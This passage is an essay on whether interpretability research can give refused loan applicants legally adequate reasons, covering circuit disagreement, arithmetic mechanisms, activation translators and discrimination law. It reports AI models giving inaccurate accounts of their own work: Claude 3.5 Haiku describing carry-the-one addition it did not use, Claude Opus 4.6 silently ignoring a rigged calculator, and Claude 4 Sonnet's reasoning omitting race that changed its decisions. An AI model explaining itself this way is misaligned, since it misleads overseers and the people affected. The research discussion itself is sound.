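The researcher behind the August experiment disputes that the circuits there were interchangeable. Two circuits that carry out the same computation should succeed and fail on the same sentences. On average, two circuits agreed about 60.3% of the sentences, in the sense that both were right or both were wrong. Given how often each was right, chance alone would produce agreement on about 59.7%. A statistic called Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement:

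(0.603 − 0.597) / (1 − 0.597) ≈ 0.015

This reply is weaker than it looks. Depending on their size, the circuits in the experiment were right between 51% and 95% of the time. Picking one of the two names at random would give the right answer half the time, so the least accurate circuits hardly performed the task, and there is no reason to expect two circuits that perform close to chance to agree. Makou and colleagues used much better circuits, each of which, except in the smallest model, recovered at least 80% of the full model's accuracy on its own band.

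The reply is stronger for the accurate circuits. At the top of the range, two circuits agreed on 92% of the sentences, but kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, so they seldom failed on the same ones. A regulator studying how the network treats applicants in general could perhaps ignore this difference in failures, but it could matter a great deal to a single applicant, because one expert's circuit might reproduce the decision in her case while the other's did not.

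### Measures that rank explanations differently

Even if the experts agreed on a list of candidate explanations, they might disagree about which is the most faithful. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega prove this in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* with a small numerical example. With lending terms added, it runs as follows. Four factors count against an applicant, and together they give her a risk score of 20. Correcting irregular wages alone would lower the score by 12, high repayments by 3, short employment by 2 and low savings by 1. Three explanations assign different weights to the factors, so each would put a different pair of reasons in a letter with room for two:

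| Reasons named | Error in predicting the effect of correcting one factor (lower is better) | Score if only these two factors counted against her (higher is better) | Fall in score if she corrected both (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages and repayments | 0 | 1 | 14 |
| Repayments and employment | 25.5 | 7 | 15 |
| Employment and savings | 28 | 6 | 19 |

Each explanation does best on one measure. The first perfectly predicts what would happen if the applicant corrected a single factor. But wages and repayments alone would give a score of only 1, because most of the score comes from combinations of factors.

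Shanklin and colleagues think that an explanation can contain several claims, such as "these factors were enough" or "without these factors, the score would have been lower", and that each measure tests one of them. They therefore don't conclude that two of the measures are wrong. The purpose of the explanation has to determine which claim matters.

They apply this to B-Shap, the method for choosing the reasons in US credit notices. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed it, and the bank later applied for a patent. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5. B-Shap splits the 4 points equally between credit history and credit use, giving each 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and recent applications.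 Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either listed reason would. If the lender's record of the applicant's credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this problem but bring back the difficulty with the two attention heads. If either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one would not remove the penalty, so neither would appear in the notice.

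In American law, the commentary on Regulation B does not require any single method for selecting the reasons for a refusal. It gives two examples, one of which compares the applicant with people who scored at or just above the passing mark, and the other with all applicants. Two analysts could follow different examples, name different reasons for the same refusal, and perhaps both comply. The third premise may therefore be stricter than the law on these notices, which requires the reasons to be accurate but not that every competent analyst would have chosen them. Shanklin and colleagues favour a comparison with someone close to the approval line, since the applicant wants to know where she fell short.

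### Making accounts comparable

Better research practice would remove some of the disagreement. Lan and colleagues pair common mistakes in interpretability research with guidelines that an auditor could check. Researchers should test an explanation on unusual inputs and on data they did not use to find it. They should report failures as well as successes, confirm that their method finds less in a randomised network, and back up correlations with experiments that change the network's activity. When they use activation patching, they should also try several kinds of prompt.

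Lan and colleagues offer these as examples, because their main proposal is a system for developing guidelines. It would include a public platform where researchers post replications, negative results and criticism of published work, and experts would gradually turn the lessons into standards. Biologists did something similar when they agreed on the minimum information required in reports of gene-activity experiments. The paper warns against treating a completed checklist as proof that a study is right, and says that nobody should rely on an auditing system until researchers have tested it in practice.

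*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) explains why the comparison with a randomised network matters. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found areas of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it ran many tests without correcting for chance results. Interpretability methods have likewise produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

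A comparison with random neurons inside the trained network is not enough to support a label. Yavuz selected 12 neurons in a model that answers questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while setting random neurons to zero had almost no effect. But giving the 12 neurons the values they had on other capital-city questions changed almost nothing, so there was no sign that they carried information about the particular question. If a similar swap barely changed the lender's estimate, the "irregular wages" label would be in doubt.

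These checks expose bad explanations, but they don't help an analyst choose between good ones. Both accounts of the four-neuron network would pass. The salmon paper makes the same distinction. Larger samples and proper statistics deal with chance variation, but analysts need more informative experiments to choose between equally good causal explanations. With the four-neuron network, for example, an analyst could leave all the neurons switched on and measure what each pair adds to the total.

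Makou and colleagues suggest running the search several times and keeping only the connections that appear in most runs. In their experiments, this raised the circuits' accuracy by about 5 percentage points. Repeating the search makes one method's results more stable but does not make different methods agree. Two alternatives to ACDC selected largely different connections, with overlaps of 28–60%.

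The August experiment's filing threshold would require the provider to disclose disagreement between analyses. The provider would list every analytic choice that a competent analyst could defend, publish the program that turns circuits into statements, and report the share of analyses that support the statement it files. The regulator would not have to decide which analysis is correct. But the result depends on who writes the list. A lender could raise its top share by adding five slight variations of a setting that favours its preferred answer. The experiment's own list omitted at least one defensible method because the software did not include it. A regulator would do better to set the list itself, before any lender has seen the results.

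Computing time would limit how often a lender could do this. The work on the 75 copying circuits took about 736 hours of graphics processor time, or roughly ten hours per circuit, and the largest model had only 1.4 billion parameters. A lender could do that once, for a general description of its network in the technical file. At the same rate, repeating even 75 analyses for each of 1,000 refused applicants would take about 736,000 hours.

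## Accurate accounts that contain no human reason

Suppose the applicant's and the lender's experts agree about every component of the network, and they are right. The argument's fourth premise is that people can then read what the components do as human reasons. Arithmetic is a good test of this premise because everyone knows the correct answers and researchers understand a few of the mechanisms in detail. Several of them are nothing like the methods people learn at school.

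### Addition with angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. This is clock arithmetic with 113 hours instead of 12. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, and it learned to do the rest.

The team found that the network turns each number into an angle and combines the angles with two identities from school trigonometry:

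cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Here a and b are the numbers and w is the angle that stands for 1. The network then gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

On an ordinary clock, w is 30 degrees. To add 8 and 7, the network would turn them into 240 and 210 degrees. The identities give a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1, which is the angle 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock. The answer 3 scores 1, but its neighbours 2 and 4 come close with 0.87. The network therefore repeats the calculation with other values of w and adds up the scores. With w at 150 degrees, the neighbours do badly:

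| Possible answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with w = 30° | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| Score with w = 150° | 0.5 | −0.87 | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 |
| Total | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The trained network mainly used five values of w. Removing those five ruined its answers, and removing everything else improved them slightly, so the account is about as well supported as any in the field.

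Similar networks can learn a different method from the same data, as Zhong, Liu and colleagues showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). The second method finds the midpoint between the two numbers on the clock face. For 8 and 7, the midpoint lies in the direction of 7.5, and doubling that gives 15, or 3 o'clock. If the numbers are on opposite sides of the clock, the midpoint is the centre, which has no direction, so the network has to rely on other values of w. Small changes in a network's design or starting numbers can determine which method it learns. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that both methods are versions of a single, more abstract procedure. They may be right, but the two methods have difficulty with different sums, and a person whose case was one of the difficult ones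 would want to know which method the network used.

Nobody would give "the cosine was 0 and the sine was 1" as a reason for answering 3, but anyone who remembers some trigonometry can follow the method and check it. Knowing a mechanism like this could be quite useful to the refused applicant.

Suppose the lender's network measures how irregularly a person is paid by placing each wage payment on a circle of radius 1 according to the day of the month, then averaging the points. If someone is paid on the 28th of every month, the points coincide and their average is at distance 1 from the centre. If the wages arrive on random days, the average is near the centre, so the network uses a small distance as a sign of irregular pay.

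Suppose the applicant is paid every four weeks, so each payment arrives two or three days earlier in the month than the last. Her 13 payments in a year spread almost evenly around the circle, and their average lies almost exactly at the centre. The network therefore treats her wages as if they were as irregular as possible, although they have arrived every fourth Friday for years.

If the lender told her only that a group of neurons "measures irregular wages", she might never discover the mistake. The unfamiliar account takes a paragraph to explain, but she could use it to win her dispute.

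### The method a model describes

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the model estimates the sum, while another computes its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. If the estimate is between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5. Yet when the researchers asked the model how it had reached its answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

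In *Josh Batson on Understanding How and Why AI Works* (Frazier, Batson and Patja, 2025), a podcast for lawyers, the Anthropic researcher Josh Batson explains how this could happen. During training, the model had to add numbers without writing out the steps, for example to predict a year after reading that something happened 17 years after 1971, and it developed its own method. It learned to describe addition from texts in which people carry the one, and nothing in training connected that description to the method it used.

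Neither path is hard to explain, so this case is not much of a problem for the fourth premise. But some lenders that use a language model to assess applications will be tempted to take a shortcut and ask the model to explain a refusal. It would probably produce the sort of reasons that refusal letters usually contain, and these might have no connection with the procedure "actually applied", which the CJEU requires an organisation to explain.

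Batson points out that judges may also write down reasons other than the real ones, but a model is easier to test, because someone can rerun it with one fact changed. He also suggests dividing the work between two models. The first reads the whole file and writes an account of the facts, and the second decides from that account alone, so people can read everything that passes between them. He admits that a first model biased against Texans might describe a Texan's case in slightly less flattering words, which could affect the second model's decision. Concept bottlenecks have the same leakage problem, except that the information leaks through scores instead of prose.

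### Hundreds of small rules

Other language models seem to do arithmetic with many rules of thumb. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four models and found that they did most of the arithmetic with about 1.5% of the neurons in each layer. Each of these neurons responds to a simple numerical pattern and raises the scores of the answers that fit it. One neuron, for example, responds when the answer lies between 150 and 180.

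Suppose the question is 226 − 68. The neuron for 150 to 180 raises the scores of 31 answers, including the right one, 158. Another might raise the scores of answers that end in 8, and a third might raise those of even numbers. No single rule produces 158, but 158 fits more of the rules than any other number does. When the team switched off the neurons for particular rules, the model got worse at the sums to which those rules applied.

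Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) describe the process differently in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They found that three models, two of which Nikankin's team had also studied, represent numbers along a helix and add them in much the same way as the clock network. The two accounts may well be compatible, since a neuron that favours answers ending in 8 responds to a pattern that repeats every ten numbers, as an angle does. If so, Kantamneni and Tegmark found a short summary of the hundreds of rules that Nikankin's team described.

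The lender may not find such a summary. For example, 300 neurons in its network might each apply a rule that raises the applicant's estimate by 0.02 percentage points, together taking it from 5% to 11%. The lender could print all 300 rules, but the applicant would have to refute 150 of them to bring the estimate down to the 8% limit. If 250 of the rules concern the timing of her wages, the lender can report that timing as one factor worth 5 points, which she can dispute. If the rules have nothing in common, she can do little more than check her data.

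Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves that some loss is unavoidable when people summarise a model. He treats an explanation as a simpler function g that approximates the model f, and measures the complexity K of each by the length of the shortest computer program that computes it. If

K(g) < K(f),

then g and f must give different results for at least one input. The proof is short. If they agreed on every input, they would be the same function and have the same shortest program. Rao concludes that no regulator can have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error all at once.

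This result is less damaging to the lender than it sounds. Rao also shows that an explanation covering only a limited range of inputs can be much simpler and still accurate, and the applicant needs an explanation only for cases like hers. In addition, his theorem is about what a model computes, whereas a component account describes how the model computes it. The clock network's task has a very short program ("add the numbers and take the remainder"), but the network's mechanism takes a page to describe. The theorem is more relevant to the lender's technical file, where a short general description of the network will be wrong about some applicants.

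### Patterns without a name

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) showed that networks can rely on patterns that people cannot see. They took small photographs in ten classes, such as cats, dogs and ships, and changed each one by an amount too small for a person to notice, until an existing network put it in a different, randomly chosen class. They then relabelled the photograph with that class. To a person, the new collection looked mislabelled, with dogs labelled as cats and ships as frogs.

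A new network trained only on this collection classified 63% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95% for a network trained on correct labels. The invisible changes must therefore have contained patterns that help to tell a cat from a dog. The researchers call a feature useful if it correlates with the right answer, and robust if it remains useful after someone makes small, deliberately harmful changes to the image. These patterns were useful but not robust, and they have no names because nobody has seen them.

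Later work suggests that the usefulness of such patterns depends partly on how the network is trained. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found them much less useful in networks that learn without labels. An applicant refused because of a nameless pattern could reasonably ask whether a network trained differently would have used it.

The nearest equivalent in the lender's network would be a combination of spacings between small card payments. An American notice could leave out why such a factor predicts default, but it would still have to name the factor, and "the spacing of your card payments" may be too vague to be accurate. The applicant couldn't tell whether the pattern was true of her or know how to change it. She could still ask the lender to show that the pattern predicts default and isn't a substitute for her sex or ethnic origin, both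 of which an auditor can test without naming the pattern.

| Why the account contains no familiar reason | Example | What the applicant could contest |
|---|---|---|
| The concept is unfamiliar but teachable | Wage payments as points on a circle | The concept itself, and whether it suits her case |
| There are too many small contributions to state | 300 rules worth 0.02 points each | Her data, and the effect of a group of rules if the group has a name |
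| The pattern has no human name | A combination of spacings between card payments | Her data, the evidence that the pattern predicts default, and its effect on protected groups |

It is unclear how common the last kind is. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. He works at the interpretability company Goodfire and was one of the early researchers who studied InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in that network's last layer were easy to interpret, which many people attributed to superposition. Cammarata blames flaws in the network's design, made worse by weak tools. He finds that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret when the network has the same size and training data but includes improvements that other engineers had since introduced.

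He calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, nameless patterns may be rarer than the work on superposition suggests. But photographs and text are full of things that people already have words for, and two years of bank transactions may not be. A neuron might also respond to more than its name covers, as when a "cat" neuron reacts to ears and whiskers but also to the invisible patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found.

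### Chess concepts that grandmasters learned

The best evidence that people can learn a network's unfamiliar concepts comes from chess. AlphaZero, a DeepMind system, learned the game by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside it for ideas that human players lacked.

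Researchers searched for directions in AlphaZero's activations that separated the moves it preferred from weaker alternatives. They kept a direction only if it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of games between strong human players, and if another network could learn it from examples. They treated each remaining direction as a concept and collected chess positions in which it determined the best move.

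Four top grandmasters first tried to find AlphaZero's moves in some of these positions. They then studied its solutions, and finally they tried new positions based on the same concepts:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, so at least some of the concepts appear to be teachable. But the numbers are small. The percentages are consistent with 12 positions per test for three of the players and 16 for the fourth, which would make the fourth player's gain a single position. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or easier positions.

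The grandmasters learned from examples rather than definitions. A regulator's expert could perhaps learn a lender's concepts in the same way, by studying hundreds of applications alongside the network's estimates. The applicant could not do this from a letter, because she would need other people's files. Chess players can also test an unfamiliar idea by playing on to see who wins, but a lender has no such test for the people it refuses, since it doesn't find out whether they would have repaid.

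### Translating activations into text

If people struggle to learn a network's concepts, a second network might translate them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model to do this. The first copy receives an activation h, the list of numbers inside the model at one point in a text, and writes a few short paragraphs z about it. The second copy reads only z and tries to reconstruct h. Training adjusts both copies to make the error

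‖h − AR(z)‖²

as small as possible, where AR(z) is the second copy's reconstruction. The finished systems recovered 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

The round trip is a substitute for directly checking whether a description of an activation is accurate. Nobody can do that check because, as Anthropic explains in its summary of the method, nobody knows what an activation encodes. Williams and colleagues point to an underlying philosophical debate about what makes an internal signal stand for cats rather than, say, cat-shaped things.

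Even so, the translations have been useful. In one test, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The translations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator and then relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this by showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were active from the start. Another experiment showed that the translations can have some causal connection with the model's behavior. The model was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit". When the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the translation, turned the edit back into activations and added it to the model, the rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

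Anthropic now relies more on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text than on complete decomposition. In his December 2026 update, Lindsey reported that this translation is proving tractable, while a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult. Anthropic bases some of its production monitors on these tools, but its interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey adds that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had likewise moved from ambitious reverse engineering to more practical work, as Smith and seven co-authors explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

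A lender could not use the method as it is, because the translator starts as a copy of the model it describes and the lender's network cannot produce text. The lender would have to train a separate language model to describe its network's activations. Each translation takes about 500 tokens, so translating a single layer for an applicant with 2,000 transactions would take about a million. The translations would describe what the network represents at each point, not how it uses that information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot reveal the algorithms a model implements, which means it could not have shown that the clock network adds angles.

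### A readable translation that is false

The translations often contain false statements. Given a text about Korean historical records, a translation may say that the text mentions a particular king when it does not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more often true than claims about its details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred in the translations of neighbouring words. They advise reading the translations for themes. They could check these claims against the text, but no such text exists for checking claims about what a model believes or intends.

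This pattern of errors is awkward for the lender. A claim like "The network was processing something about her income" is likely to be true but too vague to be useful in a letter. "She lost her job in March" is specific enough for a legal notice, but the translator tends to invent such details.

Translating into text and back does not reliably reveal invented claims. The training objective does not require the text, z, to be true or even readable. The text is readable mainly because the team first trained the translator on summaries by another Claude model, which guessed what a model would be processing as it read each passage. Deleting individual true claims from the translations harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify which claims were false.

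Suppose the lender's translator writes "seasonal work" whenever the network represents irregular wages. The second copy learns which activation the phrase stands for and reconstructs it perfectly. The lender tells the applicant that it refused her because she does seasonal work. She sends in her permanent contract, and the lender apologises and corrects its file. Her estimate stays at 11%, because the network never used the type of contract. She still doesn't know that the refusal was based on irregular wages.

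A list of neuron activations would have been no use to her either, but she would have known she didn't understand it. A fluent sentence gives her no such warning, and it may also satisfy the lender's staff. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a similar problem in brain research called reverse inference. Researchers infer that a person is having a particular experience from activity in a brain region, although the same region is active during many other experiences.

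The lender can guard against this by treating each translation as a hypothesis. If the translator produces the phrase "seasonal work", an analyst can give the network the transactions of someone with the same pay dates but a permanent job. If the translation and the estimate both stay the same, the phrase is wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a similar approach to study whether a model suspected it was being tested, which nobody can observe directly. When they made the test scenarios more realistic, the translations generally mentioned testing less often. This is reasonable evidence that the translations track something real, but the team does not claim that the translations measure how strongly the model suspects a test.

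## Causes, reasons and justifications

The argument's last premise is that a lender fulfills its legal duty by giving applicants reasons drawn from a network's components. Even if the lender has an accurate account of every component, a second analyst agrees with it, and the applicant can follow it, the applicant may still lack what the law entitles her to. This is because an account of what produced a decision does not establish whether the decision was acceptable.

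### Three answers to "why?"

The applicant could get three true answers when she asks why the lender refused her. The first describes the cause. A group of neurons had a high activation, and the last layer converted it into an 11% estimate. The second gives the consideration against her, that her wages arrived at irregular intervals. The third gives a norm, such as "a lender may refuse people who are likely to default, and may judge this from the timing of their wages".

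The causes of a decision, the reasons for it and its justifications can differ. If a software fault makes the network count one card payment twice, the fault helps to cause the higher estimate, but nobody would offer it as a consideration. A postcode can be a consideration in an unlawful decision, even if it predicts default well. A lender can also cite an applicant's irregular wages, which are real and which the law allows it to count against her, when the network actually responded to the spacing of her card payments.

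Research on components provides evidence about causes. It can link a cause to a consideration by showing that the neurons' activation changes with the timing of wages and that the estimate changes with the activation, but it cannot supply the norm. In the lender's component account, the claim that irregular wages predict missed payments rests on repayment records, and the claim that irregular wages are not a protected characteristic rests on a statute, so experiments on the neurons could not confirm either claim.

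The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in *Giving Reasons* (1995) that a reason is more general than the decision it supports. A lender that refuses someone "because your wages are irregular" implies that irregular wages count against anybody, so it commits itself, at least provisionally, to treating the next such applicant in the same way. If it doesn't, the person it refused can point to the reason in her refusal letter. The explanation "Neuron group 14 had an activation of 2.3" is also general, since the same activation would have the same effect in another case. But the lender has no policy on neuron group 14, and the group may no longer exist after the next round of training, while a commitment about wages would still apply after the network was replaced.

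Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas, in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), distinguish models that nobody can follow from models that people can follow but that make no intuitive sense. Suppose the lender replaced its network with the rule that people who pay their rent on a Tuesday are twice as likely to default. Anyone could apply this rule and check it against past loans, but the applicant would still ask what Tuesdays have to do with her. Perhaps a large landlord in a poor district collects rent on Tuesdays, in which case the rule is a rough measure of where people live. Taking the model apart would not reveal this, because the model contains no information about the landlord. Selbst and Barocas want developers to document the decisions behind a model, such as what to predict and from which data, because the model's justification often depends on them.

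### Acceptable parts in an unacceptable whole

Even if a lender supplies the norms itself, one component at a time, it could justify every part it lists and still be unable to justify the network as a whole. Inferring that a whole has some property because all its parts have it is the fallacy of composition.

Imagine 400 applicants and two facts about them. A is 1 if an applicant receives weekly wages and 0 if they are monthly. B is 1 if the applicant pays rent in cash and 0 if it goes by bank transfer. There are 100 applicants with each combination, and an ethnic minority consists of exactly those for whom A and B differ:

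| 100 applicants each | A | B | In the minority | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly wages, rent by transfer | 0 | 0 | No | 6% |
| Weekly wages, rent by transfer | 1 | 0 | Yes | 11% |
| Monthly wages, rent in cash | 0 | 1 | Yes | 11% |
| Weekly wages, rent in cash | 1 | 1 | No | 6% |

Half of the people with weekly wages belong to the minority, and so do half of those with monthly wages, so A alone says nothing about anyone's ethnic origin. The same is true of B. The lender could truthfully tell a regulator that neither fact has any correlation with it. But a later stage computes

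estimate = 6% + 5% × |A − B|,

and |A − B| is 1 for every member of the minority and 0 for everyone else. At the 8% limit, the lender refuses the whole minority and approves all the others. The later stage needs only two neurons, ReLU(A − B) and ReLU(B − A), the same arithmetic that flagged inconsistent forms in the four-neuron network.

The lender would have to justify this stage too. It might say the stage detects "a mismatch between how people receive money and how they spend it", which is accurate and sounds harmless. To see the problem, somebody would have to compare either the stage's output with ethnic origin or refusal rates across ethnic groups, which are 100% and 0%. Comparing refusal rates doesn't require knowing that the network has stages.

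Real groups are never this neat, and many small differences that add up seem more likely in practice. If 20 factors each raise the minority's average estimate by 0.2 percentage points, a reviewer who looks at them one by one may pass them all. Together, though, they raise the estimate by 4 points, enough to move it from 7% to 11%.

### Asking from outside the network

A lender can often explain a decision without any account of components. Doshi-Velez and Kortz (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, wrote for a Harvard group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists that had surveyed when American law makes people explain themselves. The occasions varied a great deal, but the explanations had much in common. Each had to answer at least one of these questions:

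- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would changing a certain factor have changed it?
- Why did two similar cases come out differently, or two different cases the same?

For Doshi-Velez and Kortz, a legal explanation relates a system's inputs to its outcomes. If the dispute is whether race played an improper part in a loan decision, someone can run the system again with only the race changed. If the outcome changes, they consider that a legally sufficient explanation. The company may want to know whether to blame bad training data or a bad algorithm, but on their account a legal explanation does not have to settle that. Explaining decisions this way also lets a company protect its trade secrets.

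On this view the fifth premise is largely irrelevant, since the lender can discharge most duties to explain without components. Doshi-Velez and Kortz acknowledge that the method works best when the disputed factor is an input that someone can change, and the lender's network receives no input for ethnic origin. A network can still reconstruct such facts from other data. Doshi-Velez and Kortz mention that shopping patterns can identify a person's age, gender and social position. They conclude that companies must collect the protected characteristics, under strict rules on their use, to test whether a system has created a substitute for them. This is difficult for American lenders, because outside mortgages Regulation B generally stops them from asking about ethnic origin.

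Changing the input is hard even with this information. Doshi-Velez and Kortz give the example of a security system that scans faces. Testing it for sex discrimination would require a second face that differed from the first only in sex. For the lender, the equivalent would be two years of transactions by the same woman with a different ethnic origin, and it isn't clear what those would look like. An analyst who can work inside the network can instead leave the transactions alone and change the network's representation of her origin.

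### A component that represents ethnic origin

Finding such a representation does not show that the network discriminates. Suppose an analyst finds a direction in one layer that correctly indicates ethnic origin for 90% of the borrowers who have disclosed it. The network may have formed it as a by-product of learning to tell shops apart. If the analyst gives everyone the same value along that direction and no estimate moves, the later layers are probably not using it. (Another component could be making up for the loss, as backup heads do, so the analyst should edit any similar directions at the same time.)

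No applicant has lost a loan because of this direction, but a review of components would presumably reject it immediately, since no lender wants to defend a part that "detects ethnic origin". The lender should record the direction and repeat the test after each round of training, because a small change in the weights could connect the direction to the estimate.

Component evidence works best for questions like this one, about whether one named factor made a difference. The analyst doesn't need to know what the rest of the network does. Applying the same experiment to irregular wages can test whether the reason in the lender's letter made a difference.

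### A factor that the models' explanations left out

The clearest published example comes from hiring. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked language models whether to interview job candidates based on their résumés. They made versions of each résumé that differed only in the candidate's name, which suggested a Black or White man or woman, and compared the interview rates. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate, in one of four wordings.

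In simple prompts, these instructions worked, and the gaps were close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for the open model Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 percentage points. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. Making them reason in writing before they answered removed these gaps, but also telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought a gap back.

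Every gap favoured Black candidates over White ones or women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page caused the gaps, but they remained about as large after that language was removed.

Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasoning for keywords and had another model read it, and found no mention of race or sex as a reason in any of the biased conditions. They looked most closely at Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it interviewed Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. For 63 résumés, changing the name reversed the decision, so the name had affected the outcome, but the model's reasoning never acknowledged this. An employer that filed these explanations as its reasons for each decision would have neutral-sounding records that all left out a factor the law forbids.

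Karvonen and Marks then corrected four open models from the inside. From a separate set of artificial examples, they calculated a model's average activations for each group and took the difference, rescaled, as the direction for race. They did the same for sex. If u is such a direction, with length 1, and v is the model's activation at some point, the corrected activation is

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u,

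where v·u measures how far v lies along the direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups. Suppose White candidates average 3 along the direction for race and Black candidates average 1. The midpoint is 2, so a résumé that scores 2.8 moves down to 2 and one that scores 0.9 moves up to 2. After the correction, every résumé has the same value. The team applied this at every word and in every layer.

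The gaps were usually below 1 point and never exceeded 2.5. On a general test of knowledge, two of the models lost less than half a point, while the two Gemma-3 models lost 1.1 and 3.7 points. Simply setting the directions to zero had damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they could not give valid answers.

Karvonen and Marks could show that race affected the decisions just by changing the names, without looking inside a model. The correction was more informative in another experiment, in which the résumés had no names. They added membership of an alumni network, either from Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, or from Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly White. The models preferred candidates from Howard and Morehouse. An employer could have replied that it was judging colleges, and Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college also signals things like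 prestige and region. But the correction they had learned from explicit signals of race also greatly reduced this gap, which suggests that the models were largely using the colleges to infer race.

The team could not edit the commercial models, because their weights are private, and most of the prompts lacked job descriptions. The study covered only two racial groups and two sexes, and all its models are now old. Because the correction changes every layer, it doesn't show where in the network the bias arises, though where it arises hardly matters for a discrimination claim.

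The lender's analyst could try the same thing with borrowers who have disclosed their ethnic origin. If moving the refused applicant's representation to the midpoint lowered the network's estimate from 11% to 7%, that would be good evidence that she was refused because of how the network represented her origin. The analyst should also test how much edits of the same size in a few unrelated directions change the estimate, and check that the midpoint edit has not removed information about her wages.

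In the example with A and B, the method could miss the minority if the analyst looked in only one layer. In a layer that represents only A and B, the average is (0.5, 0.5) both for members and for everyone else. The difference between the two averages is zero, so the method finds no direction there. The direction appears only in the later layer that computes |A − B|.

### What a claimant could prove in the United States

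This kind of evidence became less useful to American borrowers in 2026. Since 1977, Regulation B had recognised an "effects test", also called disparate impact. Under this test, a practice that looked neutral but disproportionately harmed a protected group could be unlawful regardless of the lender's intent, unless it met a legitimate business need that less harmful means could not meet as well. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published in April, removed the test.

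The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* quotes the regulation's new text, which took effect on 21 July. Using neutral criteria now counts as discrimination only if they act as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on protected characteristics. The duty to give reasons for refusing credit did not change.

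The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself covers disparate impact. The CFPB argues that the Act lacks the language about effects that the Court has relied on in other statutes. Its opponents can cite the Senate report on the 1976 Act, which stated that courts were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices", so a judge could still reject the CFPB's reading.

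Two lawsuits ask for that. Fair housing and fair lending groups and two consultancies filed the first in Washington on 27 May (Orrick, 2026, *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule*). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed the second on 29 October (announced in Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). According to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor, the plaintiffs in Washington did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, and the schedule for written arguments runs into December. The rule therefore applies for now.

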